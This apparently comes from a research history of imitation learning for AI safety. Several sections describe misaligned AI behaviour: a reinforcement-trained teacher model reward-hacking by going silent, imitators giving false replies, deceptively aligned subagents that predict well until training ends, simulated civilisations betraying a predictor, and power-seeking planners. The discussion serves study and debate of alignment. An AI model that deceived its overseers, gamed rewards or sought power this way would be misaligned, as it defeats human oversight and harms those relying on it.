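The symbol ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this formula and describes it as preserving the original policy while tilting it towards reward.

The clerk who answers letters of complaint would never falsely report that a customer is satisfied, but would rate such a reply highly if they didn't know it was false. If an honest reply scores 0.8, a false one scores 1, and β is 0.02, the false reply's odds increase by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

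| | Honest reply | False reply |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 100% | 0% |
| Clerk's policy after reward training | 100% | 0% |
| Imitator | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Imitator after reward training | 4% | 96% |

If developers could start from the clerk's own policy, the false reply would remain impossible, since zero times 22,000 is still zero. But they start from an imitator that gives the false reply one time in a thousand, and that share grows to almost all of its replies. A penalty five times as strong would keep the share below 1%, but would also limit any useful improvement.

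In 2024, Cohen and colleagues proved that this problem gets worse in new situations and that more data hardly helps. The paper, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, considers an ideal imitator that weighs up every model a computer can run and prefers models with short programs. (The authors are Cohen, Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.)

For any model of the person, this imitator also includes a second model that behaves identically until something unprecedented happens, such as the first message dated 2030, and then does whatever earns the most reward. If the second model needs 30 extra bits of program, it gets about a billionth of the first one's weight. No data can lower that fraction before the event, because until then the two models make the same predictions. After the event, the imitator still assigns at least that fraction of its probability to pure reward-seeking. A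 reinforcement learner can therefore switch to pure reward-seeking with a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most 30 bits, however long it continues.

Thirty bits is only an illustration. The code for searching through plans and updating beliefs would probably take hundreds of bits, so a strict enough limit on the divergence might still prevent the switch. But developers can't relax the limit much as they collect more data. The simplest unprecedented event does become harder to describe, but Cohen and colleagues proved that this difficulty grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without bound. They illustrate this by comparing the simplest new event in a person's last month with the simplest one in the second month of life. Makers of self-driving cars have the same difficulty, because unprecedented road conditions keep occurring even after enormous amounts of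 driving.

Total variation distance would be a worse measure of closeness. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. A policy limited to a distance of 1% from a perfect copy of a person could still do something catastrophic 1% of the time, even if the person never did it.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues also looked for this effect in Mixtral, a language model that its developers had trained only to predict text. One copy of Mixtral played a student in a written conversation. A reinforcement learner that started from Mixtral played the teacher, and a separate program rewarded the teacher for how positive the student's replies sounded. Each conversation was 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) long.

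The researchers built the teacher so that its KL divergence from Mixtral over a whole conversation could not exceed a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The smaller budget averages only 0.04 nats per token.

The teacher learned to say nothing, because a silent teacher tends to get silence in return and the reward program scored an empty reply as neutral, at 0.5 out of 1. The teacher used much of its budget early to establish the silence. After a few empty messages, Mixtral itself predicted more of them, so continuing used very little of the budget. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more rewards. With 10 nats, it was only moderately successful at keeping the conversation silent.

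The researchers then had GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, compare pairs of conversations.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against Mixtral | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| 10 nats against Mixtral | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 10 nats, 82.3% | 10 nats, 85.7% |

A policy that diverges from the original model by 10 nats can behave in a way that the model would about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues thought it implausible that even one in 22,000 of the human conversations used to train such a model included a teacher who repeatedly gave no reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." They concluded that the policy playing the teacher probably diverged more from real people than from the model that imitated them.

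That conclusion rests on an unchecked guess about the training data. Some of the effect may also be good imitation, since a real transcript with five empty messages in a row may well continue with a sixth. The experiment also didn't test whether the highest-reward policies are generally simple, which the theorem needs. But it does show a reinforcement learner finding a simple, unhelpful policy that stays within what looks like a tight limit. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the teacher was silent at least as often, so a small average divergence per token gives little protection.

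### A more cautious starting point

Cohen and colleagues proposed measuring the divergence from the cautious imitator of 2021 instead, a change they describe as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". As long as the true model remains among the serious candidates, that imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does, so a policy within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the person.

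Sometimes no policy will be close enough to the cautious imitator, and the machine will have to ask for help. The penalty would also limit how far the machine could surpass people, though the researchers expected it to allow decent superhuman performance. The main obstacle was that nobody knew how to build a practical version. A group of separately trained models might approximate the list of serious ones, but the researchers were reluctant to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because all the models might leave out the same possibility. A reader of Cohen and colleagues' summary on LessWrong thought a penalty for departing from the true policy should work automatically, but acknowledged developers can't implement it.

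Cohen and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version of the paper in July 2025. Developers of 2025 and 2026 models still add reinforcement learning to imitation of human text, often for long tasks in mathematics and programming. If a model writes 100,000 tokens on such a task and departs from its starting point by 0.04 nats per token, as the teacher's smaller budget allowed, the total is 4,000 nats, or 400 times the budget with which the teacher learned to fall silent.

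Christiano's preferred form of IDA is vulnerable to the same problem, because it too combines imitation with training for approval. A large divergence isn't harmful in itself. A model that learns to prove new theorems must also depart from what people write, but it has few errors to exploit if a program checks its proofs. After such training, though, developers can't trust the model merely because it started as an imitation of people.

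## 2019 to 2026: Whether an advanced imitator would pursue goals of its own

Reward training gives an imitator an incentive to depart from the person it copies, but some researchers think an imitator might do so even without that training. To predict people well, a model may need to contain a subagent, a process that plans and pursues goals, and the subagent might use the model for its own ends. Cohen and Hutter answered six such arguments in a paper published in AI Magazine in November 2025.

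Cohen and Hutter argue that an imitator that took over the world and let humanity die out would not be a good copy of anybody. Training a model to be indistinguishable from people therefore pushes it away from such behaviour, and they think anyone who predicts the opposite has to justify every step carefully. They do consider reinforcement learners that plan over the long term a real threat, and they want regulators to treat these differently from imitators.

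The argument assumes that an advanced imitator imitates well in the situations that matter. The opposing arguments mostly contradict this assumption, describing models that predict the recordings about as well as an honest imitator would but later do something else.

### Planning without human limits

In January 2019, David Krueger argued in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* that because people plan, a flexible model that learns to reproduce their decisions should learn some form of planning, though probably not exactly the right form. People plan only a limited distance ahead, and after a certain point they stop wanting more of a thing. A model might learn to plan without learning these limits.

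Suppose a clerk responsible for an office's printer paper orders enough for a month and then stops. A planner with the same goal and no limits would want to be certain that the office never runs out, and money, influence and protection against being switched off would help it do that. "Make sure there is paper" is also a shorter description than "make sure there is paper in the way this clerk does". If training favours simple explanations, it might favour the unlimited planner.

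Krueger was very unsure how much this mattered. He noted that small mistakes in copying a person might be harmless, and that developers could use only types of model that can't easily plan.

In an exchange with Krueger that year, Cohen first took him to mean humanlike planning towards a slightly wrong goal, and didn't expect that to end in catastrophe. Krueger explained that he meant superhuman planning, because it is presumably simpler. Cohen replied that the recordings would rule it out at once, because for most goals such a planner would take over the world or do something similarly drastic, which the people in the recordings don't do.

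This can work quickly. Suppose the unlimited planner's program is 30 bits shorter than an accurate model of the clerk, which makes it about a billion times as plausible at the start. Suppose also that the accurate model gives each of the clerk's actual orders a probability of 0.9, while the planner gives it 0.001. Each order then divides the planner's advantage by 900, so four orders remove it.

Krueger called this "a very good argument" but wasn't sure it was decisive. He still had doubts because he thought neural networks don't learn by comparing a list of rival explanations. He pictured them learning in a series of "aha" moments, in which a network finds a general idea and memorises the cases that don't fit. It might discover planning at one such moment and the restrictions on human planning only later, with a "dangerous window of time" in between.

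Cohen and Hutter argue that a model would be oddly complicated if it explained most of the recordings by human planning and a few special contexts by optimal planning. Developers couldn't collect a set of purely optimal actions, accidentally or deliberately, because people generally can't recognise which actions are optimal. No human has ever behaved optimally in the sense that involves taking over the world to make sure of achieving a goal. Cohen and Hutter also consider a messy network in which the two explanations lie close together and training settles on the wrong one, but they think an advanced learning algorithm will probably make the small change that leads to the better one.

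This describes the model that training should eventually produce, whereas Krueger was worried about the model partway through training. That stage is dangerous if developers stop training too early or let the model act while it is still learning. If they only score its predictions against old recordings, nobody carries out the half-trained model's plans, and further training can correct them.

Gaps in the recordings could make the window last much longer. If the clerk may spend only fifty pounds at a time, the limited and unlimited planners may both order one box, and no number of such orders will distinguish them. Cohen's reply works only where the two planners would act differently, and a capable planner wouldn't try to take over the world when the clerk's position meant the attempt was bound to fail.

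A commenter under *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* suggested a discriminator, a second system that tries to tell the imitator from the person, as Eva does in Christiano's game. Even a simple discriminator should recognise an imitator that takes over the laboratory by force, if the person never does so. To catch subtler schemes, which would be harder to detect, the discriminator would need access to the imitator's internal states, and the commenter hoped that spotting a scheme there would be no harder than devising it. Krueger thought indistinguishable imitation might be possible one day, but he didn't expect it "on a deadline". He was asking what could go wrong with the imitators that people might build in the coming decades.

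### Intelligent beings inside a simple program

Christiano's 2016 argument concerns an ideal predictor like the one that Cohen and colleagues studied in 2024. Such a predictor gives every program a starting weight, with higher weights for shorter programs. These weights are called the universal prior, or the Solomonoff prior after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff.

Suppose the predictor has to guess what a person will type next. One accurate program simulates the universe and then reads off the keystrokes from that person's keyboard. The laws of physics may take few bits to write down, but it takes many more to pick out one keyboard from everything in the universe. Christiano thought this left room for a shorter program that works as follows:

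1. The program simulates a different universe with very simple laws and runs it for an immense time.
2. Life evolves there, and a civilisation comes to control much of that universe.
3. The civilisation works out that its universe is a simple program, and that somebody elsewhere may be using the universal prior to make important decisions.
4. It arranges for its universe to output the data that such a predictor would be trying to match.
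5. The program predicts correctly for a while and gains weight. At a critical moment, the civilisation outputs a false prediction that serves its own interests.

Mark Xu argues in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* that many of the programs in the Solomonoff prior will contain agents with preferences, and that these agents will try to influence the prior's predictions and be able to do so effectively. If that is right, better training won't help, because even a perfect predictor of this type would go wrong.

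Cohen disputed it at length with Christiano in 2021. He argued that the inhabitants can't observe which of their actions affect the program's output. In his example, the program has 80 output instructions, each of which may write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. That makes 3⁸⁰ combinations, or about 127 bits of uncertainty, and no amount of intelligence would help the inhabitants guess the right one. Christiano answered that they could try many methods at once, such as arranging star-sized clumps of matter in a pattern, building a quadrillion cameras, or controlling the most energetic events in their universe. He expected deliberate signals to have a huge advantage over ordinary cameras and keyboards, which nobody designed to be easy for a short program to find.

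Cohen's other objection was that the civilisation is unnecessary. To match our data, it has to choose from all the situations in which somebody relies on a prediction for an important decision. A program could choose from the same situations directly without containing a civilisation, so there would be no betrayal. Cohen estimated how many bits each version would need.

| What the program must specify | Cohen's estimate |
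|---|---|
| Intelligent beings emerge | 18 bits |
| The output has not started before they do | 18 bits |
| They guess correctly how to control it | 40 bits |
| They decide to output data that matter to a predictor | 15 bits |
| They decide to betray the predictor later | 5 bits |
| Total with a civilisation | 96 bits |
| Total for choosing the data directly | 30 bits |

A difference of 66 bits would make the direct program about 70 billion billion times as plausible. But the figures were rough guesses. Cohen thought an hour's work might move his third figure to anywhere between 18 and 150, and he lowered it to 25 during the exchange. Christiano thought a program could more easily search for a signal that a civilisation had made on purpose than for "a prediction that matters to somebody". He also noticed that the two decisions in the table account for 20 bits, which implies that only one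 civilisation in a million would try this, a share he found surprisingly low, though not indefensible.

Cohen and Hutter repeat the second objection in their paper. They add that the difficulty of picking out one keyboard doesn't favour the story about the civilisation, because the civilisation has to pick out the same keyboard from everything it could imitate. They also argue that if this story were the simplest explanation of a stream of data, we should believe it about everything we have seen.

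*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that no computer can calculate the universal prior exactly, so the beings inside the programs can't calculate it either, or simulate anyone who does. One reply was that many problems can be solved by both slow and fast methods, so the beings may be able to understand a predictor well enough to influence it without being able to do its calculations.

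This argument is the least pressing one for machines that people could build. No neural network has the computing power to simulate a universe until life evolves in it, so it would have to arrive at such beings by abstract reasoning. According to Cohen and Hutter, Christiano himself considers the argument only possibly correct for the advanced systems people will eventually create. It matters more for theorems about ideal predictors. The cautious imitator of 2021 has a defence, because it asks the person whenever the models it considers plausible disagree.

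### An imitator that waits

A network could also contain a hostile planner that no civilisation had put there. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) studied trained models that are themselves optimisers, which they called mesa-optimisers. Hubinger explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that "mesa" comes from the Greek for "below" and is the opposite of "meta". People build a meta-optimiser on top of another optimiser, whereas a mesa-optimiser arises beneath one, inside the trained model. A mesa-optimiser's objective may differ from the one that the developers used in training.

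Deceptive alignment is the possibility that such a model behaves well during training to protect a different goal. Cohen and Hutter adapt the idea to imitation. In their version, a subagent in the network looks at each input, works out what the person would do and gives that answer, because training would change its parameters if it gave any other. Its predictions are as good as an honest imitator's until training ends, when it acts on its own goal. Yudkowsky thought this kind of predictor might take 14 million tests to expose.

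*Notes on Learning the Prior* suggests why training might produce an imitator with goals of its own. Good prediction may be a useful means to some goals that have very simple descriptions. Training that favors simple solutions could produce a network with one of these goals, which would predict well while bad predictions are penalized and stop doing so when it expects no more penalties.

Cohen and Hutter first criticize how people use the 2019 paper. Its examples involve reinforcement learning, and it claims only that deceptive alignment might happen. They don't think an example about one algorithm supports a conclusion about another. They then raise two objections to the adapted argument.

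The first is that the subagent must believe that it is running on a machine on Earth, that it will still exist after the next change to the network, and that its choices will one day affect the world. Predicting a person requires none of these beliefs. Each calculation starts with an input, ends with a prediction and has no visible effect on anything else. A subagent that cares only about the current calculation would predict equally well, and Cohen and Hutter think it would be simpler. It doesn't need a belief about what "it" is, because existing planning programs work without one.

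A model that learns to imitate people will know a lot about computers and AI training, because people write about them. Cohen and Hutter reply that the model must also connect its own choices to one of those computers, which adds complexity. They are probably right, but they don't estimate how much it adds. Developers who tell a model what it is and where it is running supply part of that connection.

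Their second objection is that the subagent has almost nothing to do. Some part of the network must calculate what the person would do, and during training the subagent's only useful job is to approve the result. "A rock could do that," they write. They therefore expect training to replace the subagent with a fixed "yes", or to reuse its parameters for something that improves the predictions. The subagent can't prevent this, because it can only approve or refuse, and refusing would lead training to make larger changes.

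It is less clear that training would exert much pressure on a subagent that always approves. Suppose its approval is a number between 0 and 1 that training has already raised to 0.99995, and that refusal would give the person's real action zero probability. The pressure on the decision is then about 10,000 times weaker than it would be at 0.5. The remaining pressure only makes approval during training more certain, and does little to change the goal that would later lead the subagent to refuse. Something else would have to remove the subagent, such as a penalty on unnecessary parameters or competition for space in the network.

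Cohen and Hutter do expect such competition. They compare the subagent to a network that has learned to name the subject of a picture and the artist of a recording. If developers stop training the network on recordings, it will gradually lose its ability to name artists as its parameters become better suited to pictures. But they accept that this is "not a knockdown argument". The argument depends on the network's architecture, and it is more complicated if the subagent shares parameters with the part that models people.

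The objection also assumes that the subagent supervises a separate predictor. In the 2019 discussion of Cohen's plan to imitate people, one commenter expected the agent to do the predicting itself. In this view, the first agent to form in the network would be only roughly human. Further training could then improve its predictions by making its values more human, or by making it smarter and so better at working out what a human would do. The commenter thought the second more likely. The result would resemble a person, but with stranger values and possibly more intelligence, which the plan was meant to avoid.

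Cohen argued that a model that understood how its values differed from people's would have to contain an accurate model of people as well as its own values. The model of people alone would be simpler and would predict equally well. He was fairly optimistic that developers could exclude the more complicated version by favouring programs that run quickly or use little memory. This is a better reply than the rock, because it applies wherever the agent is in the network. How well it works depends on how strongly training favours the faster or smaller program. If the extra values and reasoning take up a thousandth of a large network, the difference may be too small to matter.

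### Attention, subroutines and stories

Cohen and Hutter trace two more arguments to Yudkowsky. The earlier one, from 2008, is that good prediction requires choosing what to think about, and that these choices serve the goal of predicting accurately. A process with that goal could predict better if it controlled humanity and all of humanity's computers, so it might try to take control.

Cohen and Hutter answer that predicting the next action is a very short-term goal, and that the process has no reason to think it can affect anything beyond the calculation. Engineers work hard to keep a computer's calculations from leaking into the outside world. The process would have to exploit a leak, such as the memory accesses that send phone signals in Yudkowsky's Rubik's Cube example, without ever having seen one work. This argument has the same weakness as their first objection to deceptive alignment,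 since a process can learn about leaks from what people have written. It also fits an imitator that learns from a fixed set of recordings better than one whose predictions people read and act on, because the recordings the second kind later learns from contain the effects of its earlier predictions.

In 2023, Yudkowsky argued that if a system can simulate a human who reasons from ends to means, that ability exists somewhere inside the system. Cohen and Hutter grant this but see no danger in it. They describe the ability as a subroutine that takes a goal and a set of possible actions and returns a plan. If the imitator is predicting how a manager would get some computers manufactured, the subroutine may return a list of emails, but no factory starts work until something sends them. Developers who use the imitator as an agent do send the emails. These should be the emails the manager would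 have sent, so safety again depends on how good the imitation is.

Gwern Branwen wrote a short story in 2022 that he considered plausible enough to discuss but not likely. As Cohen and Hutter summarise it, a model that imitates human writing comes to treat its recent output as part of the origin story of a superintelligent AI, and continues as such a story would. They don't expect this to happen by default, though somebody could arrange it on purpose, as the makers of ChaosGPT did when they instructed a language model to destroy humanity. Even then, the model would write what a human author would write, and no human author knows a plan that would work.

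The reply is more reassuring about the end of the world than about smaller disasters, because a model with access to a bank account can do a lot of damage by carrying out a fictional villain's plan. The reply also applies only to models no more capable than the authors they imitate.

### Safe because it is weak

Cohen and Hutter's own argument also depends on people's limited power, because it relies on the fact that nobody has ever controlled all of humanity. A commenter under a forum summary of their paper agreed with its title but thought they had confused ability with willingness. Nobody has been able to take control, so there is "zero data" on what people would do if they could, and a faithful copy of a person who would seize power given the chance would do the same.

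Another reader defended the paper, arguing that extra wealth matters less and less to people who already have plenty, so somebody with ten million dollars has little reason to take great risks for ten trillion. The reader added that people acquire power gradually, so a good imitator would regard a sudden leap as out of character. The first commenter replied that gradual progress, too, shows what people can do and is little evidence of what they want. The commenter thought many people would take the ten trillion without anyone's consent if they could keep and spend it, and would have been surprised if the share were below 10%.

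The two agreed that very few people would want humanity to die out, so the objection does not undermine Cohen and Hutter's narrower claim about extinction. It is a stronger objection to the idea that copying people prevents tyranny. Developers could choose carefully whom to imitate, but that may not be enough. If one in a hundred of the people selected would seize power given the opportunity, a group of a hundred would still have a 63% chance of including at least one such person.

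The commenter thought imitators were safe mainly because they probably wouldn't have godlike abilities. The commenter considered this a poor basis for a long-term plan, since many AI designs are safe if they are weak enough.

### A snapshot or a learner

In 2025, Cole Wyeth relied on Cohen and Hutter's conclusion in robust augmentation and distillation, his plan to make imitators more capable. AI advisers make a person more capable, and a model then learns to imitate the advised person. The cycle resembles IDA, but Wyeth wanted to train the agent solely by imitation, without the approval rewards Christiano preferred. He accepted that nobody could fully carry out the plan yet, because current imitators aren't faithful enough in situations unlike their training data. He also expected it to put developers at some disadvantage compared with less careful methods.

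Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected that imitation captures a person at one moment, and doubted that it could reproduce how the person learns over months or years. His example was language models trained purely to predict text, which are strong in areas that people already understand, but whose weights don't change when they work something out. They can use a new idea while it is still in their context window, but Byrnes considered this a poor substitute for changing the weights. On this view, the first round of distillation replaces a person who can keep learning with a model that can't, and later rounds never restore that ability.

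Wyeth answered that humans learn, so a sufficiently good imitation of a human should learn too. He also argued that an AI that can't cope with unfamiliar situations isn't the kind he most feared. If AI systems in general become able to cope with them, he saw no reason why imitators should lag far behind.

Byrnes thought imitators might lag behind other kinds of AI indefinitely. If no human had ever played Go, an imitator would have nobody to copy, but AlphaZero could still learn the game by playing against itself. Our ancestors likewise developed language and science without a teacher. So imitators could remain limited and harmless while another kind of AI became powerful and dangerous.

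To make the disagreement precise, he proposed a test with chess. Developers train AlphaZero to 2500 Elo, the strength of a human grandmaster, and stop. They give a second network a record of everything AlphaZero did on the way from 0 to 2500 and train it to continue the process. The test is whether the second network, with its weights then fixed, could keep improving until it played at 3500, far beyond any human.

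Byrnes was sure it couldn't, and Wyeth at first agreed, calling the claim that it could "certainly false". Byrnes then asked why Wyeth expected imitation to capture years of human discovery if it couldn't capture millions of games of chess. Wyeth said he had been thinking of existing methods. He thought a future imitator would pass if it had a chess simulator and could play about as many games as AlphaZero would.

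Branwen, who joined the discussion, thought that Byrnes overrated the difficulty of getting a neural network to search. He sketched how a language model might teach itself Go. Describing a position and giving an estimated value for each of the 361 points on the board takes a few hundred tokens. A model that can read 200,000 tokens at once has room for about 200 positions, enough to examine 14 promising moves and 14 replies to each. It could use the results to correct its estimates, update its weights to predict the corrected estimates, and go on to the next position. Byrnes didn't particularly disagree, but said his point was that something has to update the weights, as this scheme does, and that developers must then ask how the updates affect the model's aims.

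In his example, a Pac-Man program imitates players who are always nice to the ghosts, then goes on learning by reinforcement with the score as its reward, and soon stops being nice. An imitator that also learns in another way is no longer a pure imitator, so Cohen and Hutter's argument doesn't apply to it.

Wyeth wanted the imitator to learn the way humans do, because learning is part of what it imitates, rather than through a separate method attached to it. At the outer level of training, developers would reward only accurate imitation of the human. At the inner level, the model would change itself as it worked, using a procedure it had acquired by imitating people who were learning. This procedure could be somewhat worse than other methods and still be good enough for his plan.

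Byrnes replied that the only practical way to find out where a learning algorithm ends up after millions of steps is to run it for millions of steps, which is no longer imitating its results. He agreed that imitation could work in principle if developers had already written down a family of learning algorithms that included the human one, and used the recordings to find which member matched, but he thought this would require reverse-engineering the brain. Wyeth saw no reason in principle why a model couldn't learn to run such an algorithm, and suspected that fairly small changes to current training methods might be enough for continual learning.

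Much of this is a dispute about future algorithms that neither man could settle. A more definite difficulty is that an imitator would have to learn how people develop over the long term from very few examples. Somebody who makes one decision a minute for 2,000 hours a year provides 1.2 million examples of a decision in ten years, but only one example of how a person changes over ten years. Cohen and Hutter's argument gives the least assurance where the recordings are sparse. A small error in the learned procedure could also alter everything the model learns afterwards.

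Wyeth's version also deliberately relies on what Krueger feared, a powerful process of learning and planning inside the model that developers had shaped only through its outputs. If the process were an accurate copy of the human one, it would be as safe as the human it came from. Byrnes argued that checking this would be difficult in practice, because developers can't test how good a model will be at cybersecurity until it has spent a long time studying the subject, and even then it may have new ideas while working as an adviser.

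## 2020 to 2026: How closely machines have imitated people

In 2018, neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano had measurements of how closely a machine could copy a person. The clearest measurements now come from chess. Programs have beaten every human player for two decades, yet the best program for predicting human moves still gets about 43% of them wrong. Language models imitate a much wider range of human behaviour, but it is harder to tell how well they do it, or even whom they are imitating.

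### Predicting a writer

A language model learns by predicting text. At each point in a document, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training raises the probability of the token the writer used. To generate text, a program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the document and repeats. If the model always gave the right probabilities, the generated text would exactly imitate whoever wrote the document. In this sense, a model trained only to predict human text imitates people.

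Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argued that predicting people takes more ability than being one of them. Suppose a web page lists numbers together with their two prime factors. To add a line, a writer can pick 101 and 103, multiply them, and write 10,403 followed by the factors. A language model such as GPT reads the line from left to right, so it sees 10,403 first and has to find the factors to predict the rest, which is much harder than multiplying them.

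Predicting ordinary text is similarly demanding. The model has to predict an experiment's result from the earlier parts of a paper, though the scientists learned it by running the experiment. It gets one pass through its layers for each token, even on a page that may have taken an essayist days to write. It also has to represent a writer accurately enough to predict which mistakes the writer will make. Yudkowsky compared such a model to an actress who can play a character's errors without being as error-prone as the character.

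The argument depends on how developers score the imitation. They score a language model by the probability it gave to the writer's actual text, so training rewards it for factoring the number. A model that can't factor the number has to guess, like the imitator with its thousand Sudoku grids, and most of the lines it generates will be false. If the model only had to satisfy a judge like Eva in Christiano's game, it could produce a good line by choosing two primes of its own and multiplying them.

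In the comments on Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, a defender of the post conceded that practically every task is harder than being a human in this sense, including chess and calculating digits of pi. A critic thought Yudkowsky had shown only that the training task is prediction, which leaves open whether the trained model works by simulating the writer. Another commenter quoted the pseudonymous writer janus, who calls these models simulators because developers can sample repeatedly from their predictions to play out the behaviour the models have learned.

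Both descriptions seem right, because the output is an imitation and the training rewards abilities that none of the writers had. Those rewards give some support to Yudkowsky's 2018 claim that a very good imitator would have formidable abilities of its own. But a real model may stop improving long before it gains any of the abilities that training rewards. One commenter thought the question no longer mattered in practice by 2024, because developers had stopped relying only on predicting human text.

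### Working out who is writing

A language model has to infer from the text who wrote the document it is continuing. Yudkowsky thought this was a hard problem in itself. He imagined somebody making up nonsense words, and a mind that could read that person's entire social media history and assign a 20% probability to the next word, "mongo". He guessed that most of the mental work would go into figuring out exactly who was talking.

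This matters for alignment because the developers want a copy of a particular trustworthy person, or at least of a trustworthy kind of person. Suppose they give a model the opening of an exceptionally good paper on AI alignment and ask for the rest. The model has learned that people write 99% of the papers with such a title, and that an AI with unknown aims writes the other 1%. It also estimates that a human author produces an opening this good once in 10,000 papers and the AI produces one half the time. The odds that the author is the AI are then

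(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.99 × 0.0001) ≈ 50 to 1

The model should therefore continue the paper as the AI would. If the paper had begun with an ordinary opening, one that a human and the AI were equally likely to write, the model would still have assigned a 99% probability to a human author.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* uses the term "simulation risk" for the danger that a model will predict the output of a malign AI. It argues that getting more from a model requires asking it to predict something less likely, which always adds to this risk. The risk also depends on the probability the model assigns to a malign superintelligence already existing. If that probability is well under 50%, asking the model to predict a world in which things have gone well can still work much better than only hoping that things go well.

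A better predictor doesn't solve this problem. In the example, the model may have exactly the right probabilities, and so zero KL divergence from the people who really write such papers, yet still imitate the wrong author. The risk is greatest when developers ask for work that no human could have done, which is what they would want from a very capable imitator.

### Programs that play chess like people

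Chess avoids most of these difficulties. The program is told whose turn it is and how strong the player is, websites have recorded billions of human games, and machines are already far better than people. McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, measured how often a program picks the move a human played. They divided players on the website Lichess into nine groups by rating, from 1100 to 1900, and took 10,000 games from each group. They left out the opening moves, which many players know by heart, and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. This left about 500,000 positions per group.

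Stockfish, the computer world champion at the time, matched the human move in 33% to 41% of positions, depending on the players and on how far ahead the program could look. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source version of AlphaZero, matched at most 46%. The researchers then trained Maia, the same type of network as Leela's, on human games, and it matched 46% to 52.9%. Each version of Maia learned from 12 million games, which is enough for Leela to go from random moves to superhuman play.

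Chess websites have long offered weaker opponents by limiting how far ahead an engine can search. This makes the engine easier to beat but doesn't make it play more like a human. The strongest version of Stockfish that McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues tested was better than the weakened versions at predicting the moves of players at almost every level, including players it would have beaten easily. Yudkowsky had thought that a copy of Christiano with five fewer IQ points and no other difference would be fairly safe. The chess results suggest that developers won't get such a copy by weakening a superhuman machine.

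Maia did better because it learned the mistakes that people at each skill level make. When a player left a queen where the opponent could take it for nothing, Maia predicted that exact mistake more than a quarter of the time. Microsoft Research's *The human side of AI for chess* explains that this success was not guaranteed, because weak players might have played good moves mixed with random, unpredictable blunders.

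The original Maia's predictions still changed erratically with rating. In a single position, the version for one rating might find the right move, the next version up might blunder badly, and the one after that might find the right move again. In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) trained one network for all ratings and checked how often the probability it gave the correct move rose steadily with the rating. This happened in 27% of positions, compared with 1% for the original Maia. Even in chess, then, it is hard to build a convincing copy of the same player with slightly less skill.

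Later programs have improved the match by a few points. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) introduced Allie, which treats a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model treats text. In *Chessformer* (2026), Monroe, Eilender and colleagues trained Maia-3 and compared it with earlier programs on 884,049 positions from fast games played in 2022.

| Program | Human moves matched | Size in parameters |
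|---|---|---|
| Maia | 51.6% | 92 million |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% | 23 million |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.7% | 175 billion |
| Allie | 55.7% | 355 million |
| Allie with search | 55.9% | 355 million |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% | 79 million |

GPT-3.5 was not designed to play chess, yet it scored higher than two programs built to imitate human players. However, it is thousands of times larger than those programs and may have been trained on many more games.

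### Why nobody can score 100%

A program can't match every human move, because people don't always do the same thing in the same situation. Suppose a player who faces a certain position many times would choose one move 60% of the time and another 40%. The best a predictor can do is always to guess the favourite, which is right 60% of the time. An exact imitation of the player would choose each move as often as the player does, and the two would agree only

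0.6² + 0.4² = 52%

of the time. An exact copy would therefore get a lower score than a program that always guesses the favourite, although that program never plays the other move and is easy to tell from the player. The usual measure rewards prediction, and it can penalise a perfect imitation.

Tang and colleagues wrote that the highest possible accuracy is far below 100%. Nobody knows what that limit is, because measuring it would require giving the same player the same position repeatedly, and most positions occur only once. So a score of 57.1% could be close to the limit or well short of it.

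Some of the apparent randomness in human chess moves disappears when a program has more information. Tarun Kumar S (2026), in *Otter*, gave a small network the last 20 moves and the time left on the clock as well as the position. The earlier moves raised its accuracy by 5.2 percentage points, and the clock time added another 2.4. In slower games, on a different test set from Maia-3's, the network's top prediction matched the human move 55.2% of the time, and the human move was among its five most likely 91% of the time.

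A finer measure uses the probability that the program gave to each human move. If P is the player and Q the program, the average number of bits by which the moves surprise the program is

H(P, Q) = H(P) + KL(P‖Q)

The program's average surprise at the player's moves is the player's own unpredictability, H(P), plus the KL divergence from the player to the program. Tang and colleagues reported a perplexity of 4.67 for the best version of the original Maia and 4.07 for Maia-2, roughly the uncertainty of a choice among four or five equally likely moves. If these are ordinary perplexities, the average surprise fell from about 2.2 bits to 2.0.

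The player's unpredictability is the same in both totals, so the divergence must have fallen by about 0.2 bits per move. The original Maia therefore diverged from the players it copied by at least that much. This is nearly four times the divergence of the imitator that asks for confirmation 80% of the time instead of 90%, and an observer would need about five moves, on average, to double the odds in favour of the right answer. The calculation gives no upper limit on the divergence, because nobody can say how much of the remaining two bits is the players' unpredictability and how much is the program's error.

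### Copying one player

Christiano's plan needs copies of particular people. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) continued Maia's training on the games of one player at a time. They compared each personal model with the version of Maia for that player's rating.

| Games the player had played | Maia for the player's level | Personal model |
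|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

When trained on only 1,000 games, the personal model was worse than a model of an average player. Training it on 40,000 games, more than most people play in a lifetime, improved the match by only about five points.

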